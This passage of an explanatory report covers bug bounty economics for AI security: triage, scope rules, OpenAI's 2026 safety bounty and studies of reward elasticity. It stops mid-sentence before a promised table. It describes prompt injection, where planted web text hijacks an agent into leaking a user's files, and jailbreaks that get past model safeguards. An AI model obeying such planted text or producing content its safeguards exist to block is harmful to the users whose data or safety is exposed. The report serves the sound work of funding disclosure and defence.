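# Bug bounty economics for AI security: cash tiers, revenue shares and recognition as incentives to researchers

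## How a bug bounty works and what counts as a flaw in an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders who report security flaws in an organization's systems under published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, and AI companies began later. OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. People who submit reports are usually called researchers, whether they hunt for flaws full-time or have jobs at other companies or universities. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

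Many AI companies have no bug bounty. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% offered money for reports, another 16% had a formal program that accepted reports without paying, and 36% gave outsiders no way to submit them.

A company runs a bug bounty so that researchers will report flaws before attackers find them, which lets it fix the flaws before anyone is harmed. Many companies hire testers instead, but testers are paid for their hours, and hours worked are a very unreliable guide to how many flaws will be found. Wang and colleagues point to differences in skill and background, to luck, and to the fact that nobody knows whether a given bug exists or how long it would take to find. The company therefore cannot identify in advance the person who will find the flaw that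 matters and offer them a contract. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) accordingly models a bounty as a search by a crowd of people who differ in ability and each decide whether the search is worth the effort.

Buying flaws one by one after someone has found them also works badly. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) lists the obstacles: the company may already know about the flaw and refuse to pay, the two sides struggle to agree on a value, and the researcher can't tell in advance which companies will deal fairly. The researcher also can't easily prove what a flaw is worth without describing it, which leaves the company with little reason to buy the information. Published rules and a reward table ease these problems because the company commits to terms before it sees the flaw.

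### The life of a report

A researcher first reads the program's scope (the list of systems and flaw types that qualify), then picks a target and searches it for flaws. This work is unpaid if it turns up nothing. Reporting a flaw takes little further work. The researcher describes the flaw, the steps that reproduce it and the damage it could do. In return for following the rules, researchers usually want safe harbor, a promise that the company won't sue or ban them. OpenAI offers it to people who test only on their own accounts, stop when they run into someone else's data and keep their findings confidential until the company approves their release.

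The company then bears the cost of triage, which means checking submissions, throwing out the invalid ones and ranking the rest. The software company GitLab publishes its internal procedure for this, *HackerOne Process*. Staff at HackerOne, the platform that hosts the program, first try to reproduce the flaw. A GitLab security engineer on weekly rotation then reviews their work and repeats the test if the impact or severity is unclear. Wang and colleagues report that most submissions to Google never lead to a bug for a product team to fix. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) warns that poor and repeated submissions can raise the cost of triage even as the total number of discoveries grows, especially once software helps to write the reports.

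Platforms shift a little of the burden of bad reports back to researchers by lowering their reputation scores instead of charging them money. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds 7 points to the researcher's score, one without a valid, reproducible issue subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10.

The company then checks whether the report is a duplicate. This step is the harshest for researchers because only the first person to report a valid flaw gets the bounty, so another may spend weeks on the same bug and earn nothing. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. The company also has to examine the same flaw twice. GitLab makes two exceptions. If a second report shows that GitLab wrongly dismissed an earlier one, GitLab reopens the earlier report and gives the later researcher a thank-you bounty. If the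 second report demonstrates a worse impact than the first, its author receives the difference in bounty between the two severity levels.

The company then rates the severity of each report that passes screening. GitLab's engineers use CVSS, a standard scoring system that considers how an attacker would reach the flaw and what it would expose, and the score determines the bounty. Google publishes maximum rewards, but its reviewers decide the final amount, with bonuses and penalties for factors such as report quality. Researchers have little leverage at this point because they have already disclosed the flaw, and, unsurprisingly, the studies of bounty hunters that Piao and colleagues review repeatedly find disputes over severity.

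*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) sets out the textbook order, in which the company fixes the flaw and then pays, but practice is looser. GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage for flaws of medium severity and above, and after 30 days it may pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed the fix. Early payment matters to people who live off bounties, because otherwise they have to wait for the company's engineers to finish the repair. The company's product teams do that work, and reward tables don't include the expense.

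The last step is disclosure. GitLab publishes the details 90 days after it releases the patch, while OpenAI aims to authorize publication within 90 days of receiving the report. Until then, the researcher has to stay silent about the flaw. Researchers can also get less public credit for flaws in AI products than for flaws in software that customers install themselves. OpenAI, for example, generally does not assign a CVE number, an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, to flaws on its own servers.

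### Three kinds of AI finding

All of this assumes that everyone can recognize a flaw, which in AI systems depends heavily on the type of finding.

Some findings are ordinary software flaws in an AI product. For example, a broken permission check that lets one customer read another's conversations has little to do with the language model. Companies almost always accept reports of such flaws. Among the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, Piao and colleagues counted nine mentions of unauthorized data access and eight of authorization failures, all in scope.

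Other attacks go through the model and do concrete harm to somebody. The standard case is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them. If an assistant then leaks its user's private files, the leak has a victim and the company can verify it. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted it.

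A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. Some jailbreaks only produce forbidden text, which often only the person who asked for it sees. As of August 2025, just three of 11 policies accepted jailbreaks, and one in seven accepted hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These counts are small, but the ordering is clear enough.

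Whether a flaw qualifies for a reward tends to depend on its consequence rather than the technique used. Under its October 2023 criteria, Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing, and rejected jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. It accepted training data extraction that leaks sensitive, non-public information, and rejected extraction that recovers public text. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the separate AI program Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such, but pays for attacks that alter a victim's data or leak it without approval. A prompt injection presumably still earns a reward there, but only if it causes such harm.

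### Why companies left jailbreaks out

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty program in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, harmful advice, malicious code written on request and hallucinations, unless the finding also had a verifiable security impact on a covered service. OpenAI explained in the rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research. People could report these issues through a separate form, without pay. OpenAI extended safe harbor to this research and allowed rewards for academic work on model safety in very limited cases.

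The argument has some force when the steps above are applied to a jailbreak. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) says that bounty programs conventionally define a valid flaw as one that is reproducible and fixable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a triager who sees it fail can't tell whether the report is false or the attack just failed on that run. Duplicates are also hard to identify, because it is unclear whether two researchers who get the same forbidden answer with differently worded prompts have found one flaw or two. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* guide avoids this question by advising companies to pay a fixed amount for each safety outcome, because many methods can trigger the same issue. Jailbreaks are also hard to fix, since there may be no faulty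 line of code to replace. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has noted that patches for machine-learning flaws often close the hole only partly and make the system slower, more expensive or less capable.

Other companies mostly gave different reasons. When Piao and colleagues tallied why policies excluded AI flaws, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four cited low risk. Only two said they could not patch the problem, although that is the reason people quote. Much of the reluctance seems to have come from a judgment that rude or inaccurate text did not hurt anyone enough to justify paying a bounty.

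That judgment looks weaker as models become able to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google's claim that content problems need long-term work across disciplines is also disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both authors work in AI safety research and want companies to open more reporting channels, so they have a stake in the answer. Still, blocking a known class of attacks is enough of a fix for a bounty program, even if the next class gets through. The strongest remaining objection is about counting, because a program has to define what one jailbreak is before it can set a price for it.

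### The 2026 safety program and the 50% rule

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its older security bounty continues alongside it, and staff can move a submission from one to the other. OpenAI raised the security bounty's rewards in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

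Most of the new scope concerns agents, AI products that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, making it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. It also accepts reports of its agents performing disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or other actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Beyond agents, the program covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, and ways to bypass the company's account controls, such as evading a ban.

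For hijacked agents, OpenAI also requires that the behavior be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This addresses the problem of varying behavior by reducing the number of attempts a triager needs to confirm a report. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it four times has a 94% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works one time in twenty, the triager needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance. The announcement does not state how many trials count, so the rule is less clear for attacks near the threshold. Over ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 30% will still succeed at least five times about 15% of the time.

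The threshold reflects how hard a report is to check more than how dangerous the flaw is. An attack that works on one attempt in twenty does not qualify, though it would still compromise about fifty of every thousand people exposed to it. OpenAI also shifts some of the repair work to researchers. The top reward goes to consistently reproducible, high-severity reports that include clear recommended mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

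The public program continued to exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws outside the listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These criteria are based on the 2023 reasoning.

Some companies now pay for jailbreaks through narrow, invitation-only programs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) rewards universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a wide range of prompts, and tests them against a fixed set of harmful biological questions. This avoids much of the counting problem, because the company pays for a technique rather than for each bad answer, and the question set defines success. OpenAI (2026) turned a similar biology bounty into an ongoing private program in July 2026. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still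 excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

AI flaws also need their own severity scale, because CVSS was built for software. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Because existing tools improve, the same jailbreak can score lower over time. One that got a model to find a famous old vulnerability would rate as serious if nothing else could find it yet, but would rate zero once every scanner could.

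### Measuring the response to a reward

Economists measure how the number of valid reports responds to rewards with the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. Suppose a program receives 40 valid reports a month and pays $1,000 for each. If it raises the reward by 50%, to $1,500, and reports rise by 25%, to 50 a month, the elasticity is 0.5. Because the company pays the higher reward for all 50 reports, monthly spending rises from $40,000 to $75,000, and the ten additional reports cost $3,500 each. Wang and colleagues calculate elasticities for Google using the average reward paid per bug, because the posted maximum can rise much faster than what researchers receive.

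Of the ten additional reports, perhaps six come from researchers who already took part and now put in more time or aim better, which economists call the intensive margin. The other four come from newcomers, the extensive margin. The split matters to a company because regulars know the product but may be moving hours over from another company's program, while newcomers may look in places the regulars have stopped checking.

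The elasticity of reports, meaning how much their number changes when rewards change, depends on how the program counts flaws. A broken permission check is one flaw no matter how many people describe it. But if a program pays for every prompt that draws out a forbidden answer, reports could double after a raise in rewards, giving a high elasticity, even if the extra reports reveal no new weakness in the model.

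## How a researcher decides where to look

A larger reward produces more reports only if it changes somebody's decision about where to spend an evening or a week. That decision comes down to a short calculation:

expected payoff = chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first × chance of acceptance × (cash + value of recognition) − cost of time and tools

The cost of time is what the same hours would bring in their next best use, such as another company's program, a paid job or coursework. A researcher who cares only about the average result should search if the payoff is above zero. The three chances multiply, so the expected reward shrinks quickly. If each is 50%, only one search in eight earns a reward on average.

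Data from Bugcrowd, one of the two largest bounty platforms, give a rough idea of two of these chances. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) uses the platform's submission records, including duplicates and invitation-only programs, which outsiders rarely see. Among people who joined in 2019, 43% of that year's submissions were valid, and 15% of the valid ones were first and earned the reward. For people who had joined in 2017 and were still active, the figures were 53% and 43%. A newcomer's submission therefore paid about 6% of the time and a veteran's about 23%. The gap is presumably due partly to experience and partly to weaker researchers giving up. Between 71% and 76% of newcomers were gone a year later.

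The rival platform HackerOne looks similar. According to *Making Markets for Information Security*, about 19% of vulnerabilities reported there led to a visible cash payment. The payments totaled just over $25 million, an average of roughly $1,740 for each of the 14,371 researchers in the data.

### A student and a professional

The table applies the formula to two imaginary people. The chances of being first and of being accepted are the 2019 Bugcrowd figures, and the other numbers are invented.

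| | Student, new to bounties | Full-time professional |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance of finding something to report | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of being first | 15% | 43% |
| Chance of acceptance | 43% | 53% |
| Cash | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of recognition | $2,000 | $500 |
| Expected reward | $97 | $1,914 |
| Cost of tools | $20 | $200 |
| Next best use of the time | $400 | $1,500 |
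| Expected payoff | −$323 | +$214 |

On these numbers, the student should take the part-time job. Many students still look for flaws, probably in part because they learn from it. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) counts learning among the rewards of bounty work. Learning is not part of the multiplication because the student gets it even when the search fails. If it is worth a little over $8 an hour, the 40 hours are worth spending.

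The professional comes out slightly ahead, but a rival program worth $1,800 a week instead of $1,500 would draw this person away. The formula also omits risk. With an 18% chance of a payment in any week, the professional has about a 7% chance of going a whole quarter without income, and someone with rent to pay may prefer a salary even if it pays less on average.

### Which term each reward changes

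Cash tiers and bonuses raise the cash term, but the three chances discount the increase. An extra $1,000 adds $182 to the professional's expected reward but only $32 to the student's, so a general raise mostly benefits people whose odds are already good. It can also attract newcomers with good odds. Wang and colleagues found that when Google raised its rewards, existing researchers moved to more valuable targets and new top researchers joined. A revenue share also belongs in the cash term, but the researcher has to guess how much the company will earn and when.

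Named credit, co-authorship and advisory seats raise the value of recognition, which makes up two-thirds of the student's reward in the table and about 5% of the professional's. Researchers who weren't first to report a bug can also get some recognition. Bugcrowd gives them points for valid duplicates, which make an invitation to a private program more likely.

An invitation mainly changes the chance of being first. In spring 2019, 57% of valid reports to Bugcrowd's private programs earned the reward, compared with 20–22% in public ones. If the student's chance rose from 15% to 57%, the expected payoff would improve from −$323 to −$52, much more than it would from doubling the cash. This overstates the benefit to a beginner, because the other invited researchers are good. *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) found that public programs attract more researchers,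 while private ones tend to get better researchers and better submissions.

Clear rules raise the chance that a report is accepted. OpenAI's 50% rule for attacks on agents does this but also adds work, since a careful researcher will repeat the attack many times before reporting it. Free access to a model reduces what a researcher spends on tools, and safe harbor reduces the legal risk they also have to weigh.

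Tools for finding software flaws have become much cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 AI models and found that one open model could handle a set of basic research tasks for under $0.70 in total. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that, in a test, finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, cost $43 in July 2026 and $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for this work, and it aimed the models at code it knew contained a flaw, whereas a researcher also pays for the searches that find nothing. If everyone's tools get cheaper at once, each researcher is less likely to find a flaw first, which may cancel much of the saving.

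### Why researchers move to new programs

A researcher's chance of finding a flaw depends partly on how many they have already found in the same program. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) collected the dated rewards of 35 public HackerOne programs up to February 2016. They estimated that, within a single program, the frequency with which a researcher reaches a k-th rewarded find falls as k^−1.85, while their total reward by then rises as k^1.40. The product, which the paper uses to measure expected payoff, falls as k^−0.45, so by the tenth find it is about 35% of its value at the first.

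Across all programs, the chance of making a kth find falls more slowly, as k^−1.05, and the total reward rises as k^1.24. Expected payoff therefore rises slightly, and is about 55% higher at the tenth find than at the first. A researcher does better by spreading finds over several programs than by continuing to search one.

Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing. Each person has a particular mix of skills and habits that exposes flaws other people miss. Once they have found the flaws that mix is suited to, the next one is much harder to find, because people can't easily change how they think.

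This is plausible, but the curve is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it counts how many researchers reach each number of finds and so mixes more and less able people. Read literally, it gives someone with one find about a 28% chance of a second, and someone with ten finds about an 84% chance of an eleventh. Testing whether one person's chance falls would require following individuals and recording the hours they spend, and the data don't include search costs.

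The evidence on researchers moving between programs is more direct. After a program launches, its rate of discoveries falls roughly as t^−0.4, so a typical program gets about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first. Twitter's program was an exception, with a nearly constant rate. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Higher bounties at the new programs also seemed to draw reports away, but this effect was only weakly significant, and in only one version of the regression. The authors expected older programs to lose the most but found the opposite.

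Maillart and colleagues draw three lessons for managers. The first is to spend more on recruiting new researchers than on keeping those who have already done well. In their data, a program with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds. They criticize Uber for using its bounty program to pick people to hire, since researchers with no hope of a job may lose interest. The second lesson is to treat a major software update like a launch, publicizing what has changed and perhaps raising rewards for a while. Managers can also lower rewards when staff are overloaded. The third is to make reporting and payment quick and predictable, so that the black market tempts fewer researchers.

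The second lesson may suit AI companies particularly well. A new model can behave differently throughout, so its release could give even researchers who had run out of ideas on the previous model a reason to search again. But a jailbreak that carries over from the old model would give researchers who had regularly worked on it a head start. The 2016 data cover ordinary software, so they don't show which effect is larger.

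### A race against attackers

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, presents a mathematical model of how a software company should set its bounties when criminals as well as honest researchers are searching for flaws. The company first chooses a release date, a bounty for severe flaws and another for minor ones. Three groups then decide how hard to search. Expert honest hackers can find both kinds of flaw, but in the main version of the model they concentrate on severe ones because these pay better. Non-experts can find only minor flaws. Malicious hackers look only for severe flaws, which they can exploit for money.

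Only the first finder gains anything. Each hacker's effort rises with the reward and with the probability that a flaw is there to find, and falls with the cost of effort and the number of rivals. For a severe flaw, the company's best bounty p is:

p = ½ [L + (c_h / c_a) W − r] − ½ c_h (m + n)(m + n − 1) / (mK)

L is the company's loss if an attacker finds the flaw first, W is the attacker's expected gain, and r is the value of recognition to an honest expert. There are n honest experts and m attackers, and c_h and c_a measure how costly effort is for each group. K is the probability that a severe flaw remains in the released product.

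The main results come from the first bracket of the formula. When effort costs honest experts and attackers the same, the company should add $5,000 to the bounty if attackers stand to gain another $10,000, and cut the cash by $500 if it makes recognition worth $1,000 more. In the second case the expert's total reward still rises by $500, so the company gets more effort for less cash. The last part of the formula lowers the bounty when many honest experts are searching, because each extra dollar then has less effect on who finds the flaw first. For a minor flaw, the best bounty is half the expected cost of leaving it for users to discover.

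The result comes from a change in who finds a severe flaw first. A bounty makes honest experts search harder, so they find the flaw before attackers more often, and the company swaps some of its risk of a very large loss for a payment it sets itself. The authors prove that a bounty program raises profit whenever the attackers' advantage, after allowing for recognition and the cost of effort, lies within a certain range. Above that range, the bounty needed to beat the attackers costs more than it is worth. The proof leaves out the fixed cost of running a program, so a small company could still lose money on one.

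The model also implies that a company running a private program should invite about five experts if it faces ten attackers, and about fifty if it faces a hundred. More invitations would lower each expert's chance of winning and so reduce effort. Maillart and colleagues favor as many researchers as possible because they assume that each newcomer can find something the others can't, whereas the experts in the model are interchangeable and race for the same flaw. A company that mostly gets duplicate reports is closer to the model's assumptions and should probably invite fewer people.

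Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang did not test their model on data, and they treat who is honest and who is malicious as fixed, so nobody in the model is tempted to change sides. The model should fit an AI agent that leaks private files fairly well, since an attacker has something to gain and there is a flaw the company can fix. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the race in the model ends with the first discovery, after which the company repairs the flaw. If a repair blocks only some versions of a jailbreak, an attacker who comes second can still use the others.

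### What happened when other work disappeared

The same reward can become more attractive when the alternatives get worse. The pandemic provided a rough test in 2020, when many people lost their jobs or went on leave. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues compared activity on Bugcrowd from March to May 2020 with the same months in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021.

| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
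| Submissions | 21,157 | 53,098 | 30,955 |
| Valid submissions, including duplicates | 9,525 | 25,864 | 10,195 |
| Different flaws found | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |
| Share of valid submissions that earned the reward | 36% | 16% | 37% |

The number of active researchers grew by 53% in 2019 and 72% in 2020. Newcomers made 38% of all submissions in 2020, but their submissions fell by 89% the next year. Earlier groups of newcomers had cut theirs by 43–62% in their second year. The authors take this as a sign that many of the 2020 newcomers went back to ordinary work once companies were hiring again.

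Researchers found few additional flaws despite the extra effort. The number of distinct flaws rose by 23%, about the same as the 21% rise of the previous year. In public programs, the only ones open to most newcomers, valid submissions rose from 5,417 to 17,429, but distinct flaws rose only from 1,109 to 1,145. The average reward per valid submission fell by two-thirds, to $122, mostly because so many people were finding the same flaws.

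It is less clear that lost jobs caused the surge, since the data don't record who had lost a job. Companies' demand for reports also changed. HackerOne's bounty payouts rose by 29% compared with the first two months of 2020, SC Media reported, and 30% of the 1,400 security leaders it surveyed said they had become more open to outside reports. Bugcrowd's active private programs nearly doubled. Submissions from India rose from 9,335 to 31,673 and those from Turkey from 472 to 7,724, together about 93% of the increase. Job losses were worldwide, so something more local, such as word spreading among students, may have played a part.

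Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues argue that researchers would have found more than twice as many flaws if the number of programs had grown as fast as the number of researchers. This assumes that the additional programs would have had as many findable flaws as the existing ones. The finding about duplicates doesn't depend on that assumption, and it matters for AI companies that hope to attract many researchers. If thousands of beginners try the same well-known tricks on one chatbot, the company will pay to triage a lot of duplicate reports and learn little.

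### Selling to an exploit broker

Some researchers could also sell to exploit brokers, who buy working attacks on zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and resell them, often to governments. The broker Crowdfense announced a $30 million buying program in 2024. SC Media listed its prices as $5–7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android, $3–5 million for iMessage or WhatsApp, and up to $3 million for Chrome. According to ForkLog, Google paid about $17 million in bounties in all of 2025, less than the cost of three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's top price.

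Criminal buyers pay less. The Russian security company BI.ZONE put the price of exploits for known flaws in web applications at $500 to $10,000, and of zero-days in corporate equipment at $50,000 to over $100,000, as reported in CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026).

These prices make selling to a broker look more tempting than it is. A bounty program may accept a description of a flaw and the steps to reproduce it, while a broker wants a reliable attack, which often means chaining several flaws together. The sale is also uncertain. d'Antoine (2026), whose employer works in this market, explains in *Introducing the Half-Day* that buyers generally don't specify what they want and can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, and that it may lose value while it stays on the market. AI adds to the risk because models now search popular software so heavily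 that somebody else may soon find the same flaw. In the formula, a broker offers far more cash, but with a lower chance of acceptance and higher costs, including legal risk and, for many people, a bad conscience.

The broker market for AI flaws looks thin. Crowdfense's 2024 announcement covered phones, browsers, messaging apps, enterprise software and wireless chips, and the parts Security Affairs quoted don't mention AI models. BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on criminal forums from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% and WordPress for 15%, and *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) names no AI model among the products. The forum evidence is suggestive at best, since many sellers have moved to private channels.

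Attackers do have some use for ordinary software flaws in AI products. Google's threat researchers counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026 and confirmed attacks on only a handful, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is similar to the rate for all flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers exploited 0.23%, or about five in 2,076. One of the exploited flaws let attackers take over the host machine and steal the keys to paid AI services, which they could resell.

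Researchers who find this kind of flaw also have a legal alternative. The hacking contest Pwn2Own included the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among its targets in Berlin in 2026, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Companies that make these assistants have to compete with contests now, and perhaps with brokers later, because the tools run on developers' own computers and can reach valuable code.

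A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is harder to sell as an exclusive product because the company can disable it for every user at once, without notice, by changing the model or its filters. The finder's alternatives are more likely to be a public post, a research paper, a job application or a rival company's program. Most of these bring recognition, so an AI company that asks for silence has to compensate the finder for lost recognition as well as time.

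## What larger bounties change: the measured effects

Two studies have measured how many more flaws a company receives when it raises its bounties. One compares programs on HackerOne with one another and over time, and the other follows Google through a large raise in 2024. Both find that doubling pay is associated with roughly 20% more reported flaws. At Google, reported flaws in the most important products increased far more than the rest. Because the overall gain looks small for the money, the case for large bounties depends heavily on how reliable that Google finding is.

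### Programs on HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne's records of private and public programs from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked at the company. Each of the more than 3,800 observations is one program in one month. All the programs started out private, paid cash and bought HackerOne's management service, and together they received over 50,000 valid reports. The median bounty was $367, and the median program received four valid reports a month.

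The study uses a regression, which estimates how the number of valid reports varies with the bounty while holding other factors constant. These include the program's age, how fast the company resolves reports, its revenue, its industry and its Twitter following. In simplified form:

reports per month = b × ln(bounty) + effects of the other factors

The main versions of the regression put b between 0.68 and 0.79. Because the bounty enters as a natural logarithm, b links a percentage change in pay to a number of reports. Doubling the bounty adds b × ln 2 reports, which is about 0.55 a month if b is 0.79. Dividing b by the number of reports the program already gets turns the increase into a percentage as well, which gives the elasticity:

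elasticity = b ÷ reports per month

For the median program, the elasticity is between 0.17 (0.68 ÷ 4) and 0.20 (0.79 ÷ 4). Sridhar and Ng give the range as 0.1 to 0.2. In a further version that separates public from private programs, b falls to 0.55 and the elasticity to 0.14.

These figures hold only at the median. The regression assumes that a given percentage raise adds the same number of reports to every program, so the elasticity is lower for busier programs. At the average volume of about 13 reports a month (50,000 reports over 3,800 program-months), the elasticity is only about 0.06. A program with one report a month would have an elasticity of up to 0.79. This pattern follows from the form of the equation and is not evidence that busy and quiet programs respond differently.

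### What the instruments do and don't fix

Some factors in the regression could be both causes and effects of report volume. A company that receives many reports will take longer to resolve them, and a good year for existing programs may persuade other companies to open their own. Economists address this with an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause.

Sridhar and Ng used the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the previous nine months as an instrument for the number of new programs, on the theory that breaches in the news push company boards to sign up. For resolution time, they used the same program's resolution time three months earlier, which this month's reports can't have affected.

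Neither instrument applies to the bounty, so the estimate for pay is still a correlation, and companies don't set pay at random. A manager may raise bounties because reports are falling. High pay then coincides with few reports, and the regression understates the effect of the raise. One version compares each program only with itself in other months. This removes lasting differences between companies, such as the quality of their code, but not the bias from managers reacting to slow months.

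The more serious gap is that Sridhar and Ng had no reliable measure of how severe each flaw was. They also had no reliable measure of how much code each program opened to researchers. Severe flaws pay more and are harder to find, so a month in which researchers report one severe flaw and little else looks in this data like a month of generous pay and a weak response, even if the company never changed its rates. Sridhar and Ng accept that they probably underestimate the elasticity as a result.

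The result also depends on how the bounty enters the equation. When the regression uses the median bounty in dollars instead of its logarithm and compares each program with itself, the coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, it implies an elasticity of about 0.03 for the median program. Without the within-program comparison, the dollar version gives a statistically significant elasticity of about 0.09. All of these estimates are low, so the conclusion that volume responds weakly to pay still holds, but they aren't reliable to the second decimal place.

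A program's age seems to affect how many reports it receives much more than its bounties do. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median is four. By the study's estimates, a company would have to multiply its bounties by more than forty to make up that difference. That is too large an extrapolation to base a budget on, but it suggests that an old program with an unchanged scope can't easily return to its early report numbers by raising bounties. Sridhar and Ng think opening more code to researchers may offset some of the decline.

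### Google's raise in July 2024

Google's main program covers most of its websites and applications, and its rewards had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024 the company raised them sharply, taking the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, compared the flaws researchers reported before and after the increase. They had two advantages over the HackerOne study: the increase happened on a known date, and Google's reviewers had labeled each flaw by the importance of the target, the severity of the attack and the quality of the report.

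The treated group consists of the programs with higher rewards, which are the main program and the Cloud program that Google split off in October 2024 with similar rewards. From January 2023 to December 2024, the treated group received reports of 957 bugs from 487 researchers, excluding duplicates. The untreated group, two programs for product abuse and open-source software, kept its reward tables and received reports of 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

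Wang and colleagues also left out bugs from special grants and in-person events. This omission probably makes the raise look less effective than it was, because several of these took place after July 2024 and drew top researchers away from their usual searching.

The simplest comparison is between the 18 months before the raise and the six months after it. In the treated group, bugs rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while average pay per bug rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. That is an elasticity of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.45.

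A before-and-after average can mislead if bugs were already increasing. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one straight line to the months before a change and another to the months after it:

bugs per month = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂(D × T)

T is the number of months since July 2024, and D is 0 before the raise and 1 from July onward. β₁ measures the jump between the two lines in July, and β₂ measures how much steeper the second line is. If nothing else changed that month, the jump is the immediate effect of the raise.

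The method is not well suited to this case. Researchers can take weeks or months to find a bug, so even a very successful raise might change the slope rather than cause a jump in July. The six monthly points after the raise are also too few to estimate a line precisely. In an early version of the paper, the estimated jump was 13 bugs a month, with an interval from −2.5 to 28.6. The current version provides only weak evidence that the raise caused the overall increase. Its p-value for the overall jump is 0.27, which means that chance alone would produce a jump of at least that size about 27% of the time.

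### Flaws in the most important products

The evidence is better for Tier 0, Google's label for its most sensitive domains and for flaws with global impact. Bugs in this tier rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month (900%), while the average payment per bug rose from $7,417 to $16,626 (124%), giving an elasticity of 7.24. The jump in July is also statistically significant (p = 0.028).

The Tier 0 estimate is based on only six bugs in the 18 months before the raise (0.33 a month) and 20 in the six months after it (3.33 a month), so the confidence interval for the elasticity is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4. If researchers had found three more Tier 0 bugs before the raise, the estimate would have been about 4.6. Google also redrew the columns of its reward table in July 2024, so a change in how reviewers sorted bugs could account for part of the increase. Still, the bottom of the interval is about ten times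 the overall elasticity, and it would take a lot of chance variation or relabeling to explain the whole increase.

The other two measures of value responded less. For reports that reviewers labeled high-merit, meaning exceptional in quality, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.16 in the early version of the paper to 1.34 in the current one. For bugs rated high or critical in severity, it went from 0.26 to 0.24, barely above the figure for all bugs. With larger bounties, researchers looked at more important targets and probably wrote better reports, but there is little sign that the bugs they found were more severe.

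The next table compares Tier 0 with everything else. The bottom row is calculated from the other two, and the last column is worked out below.

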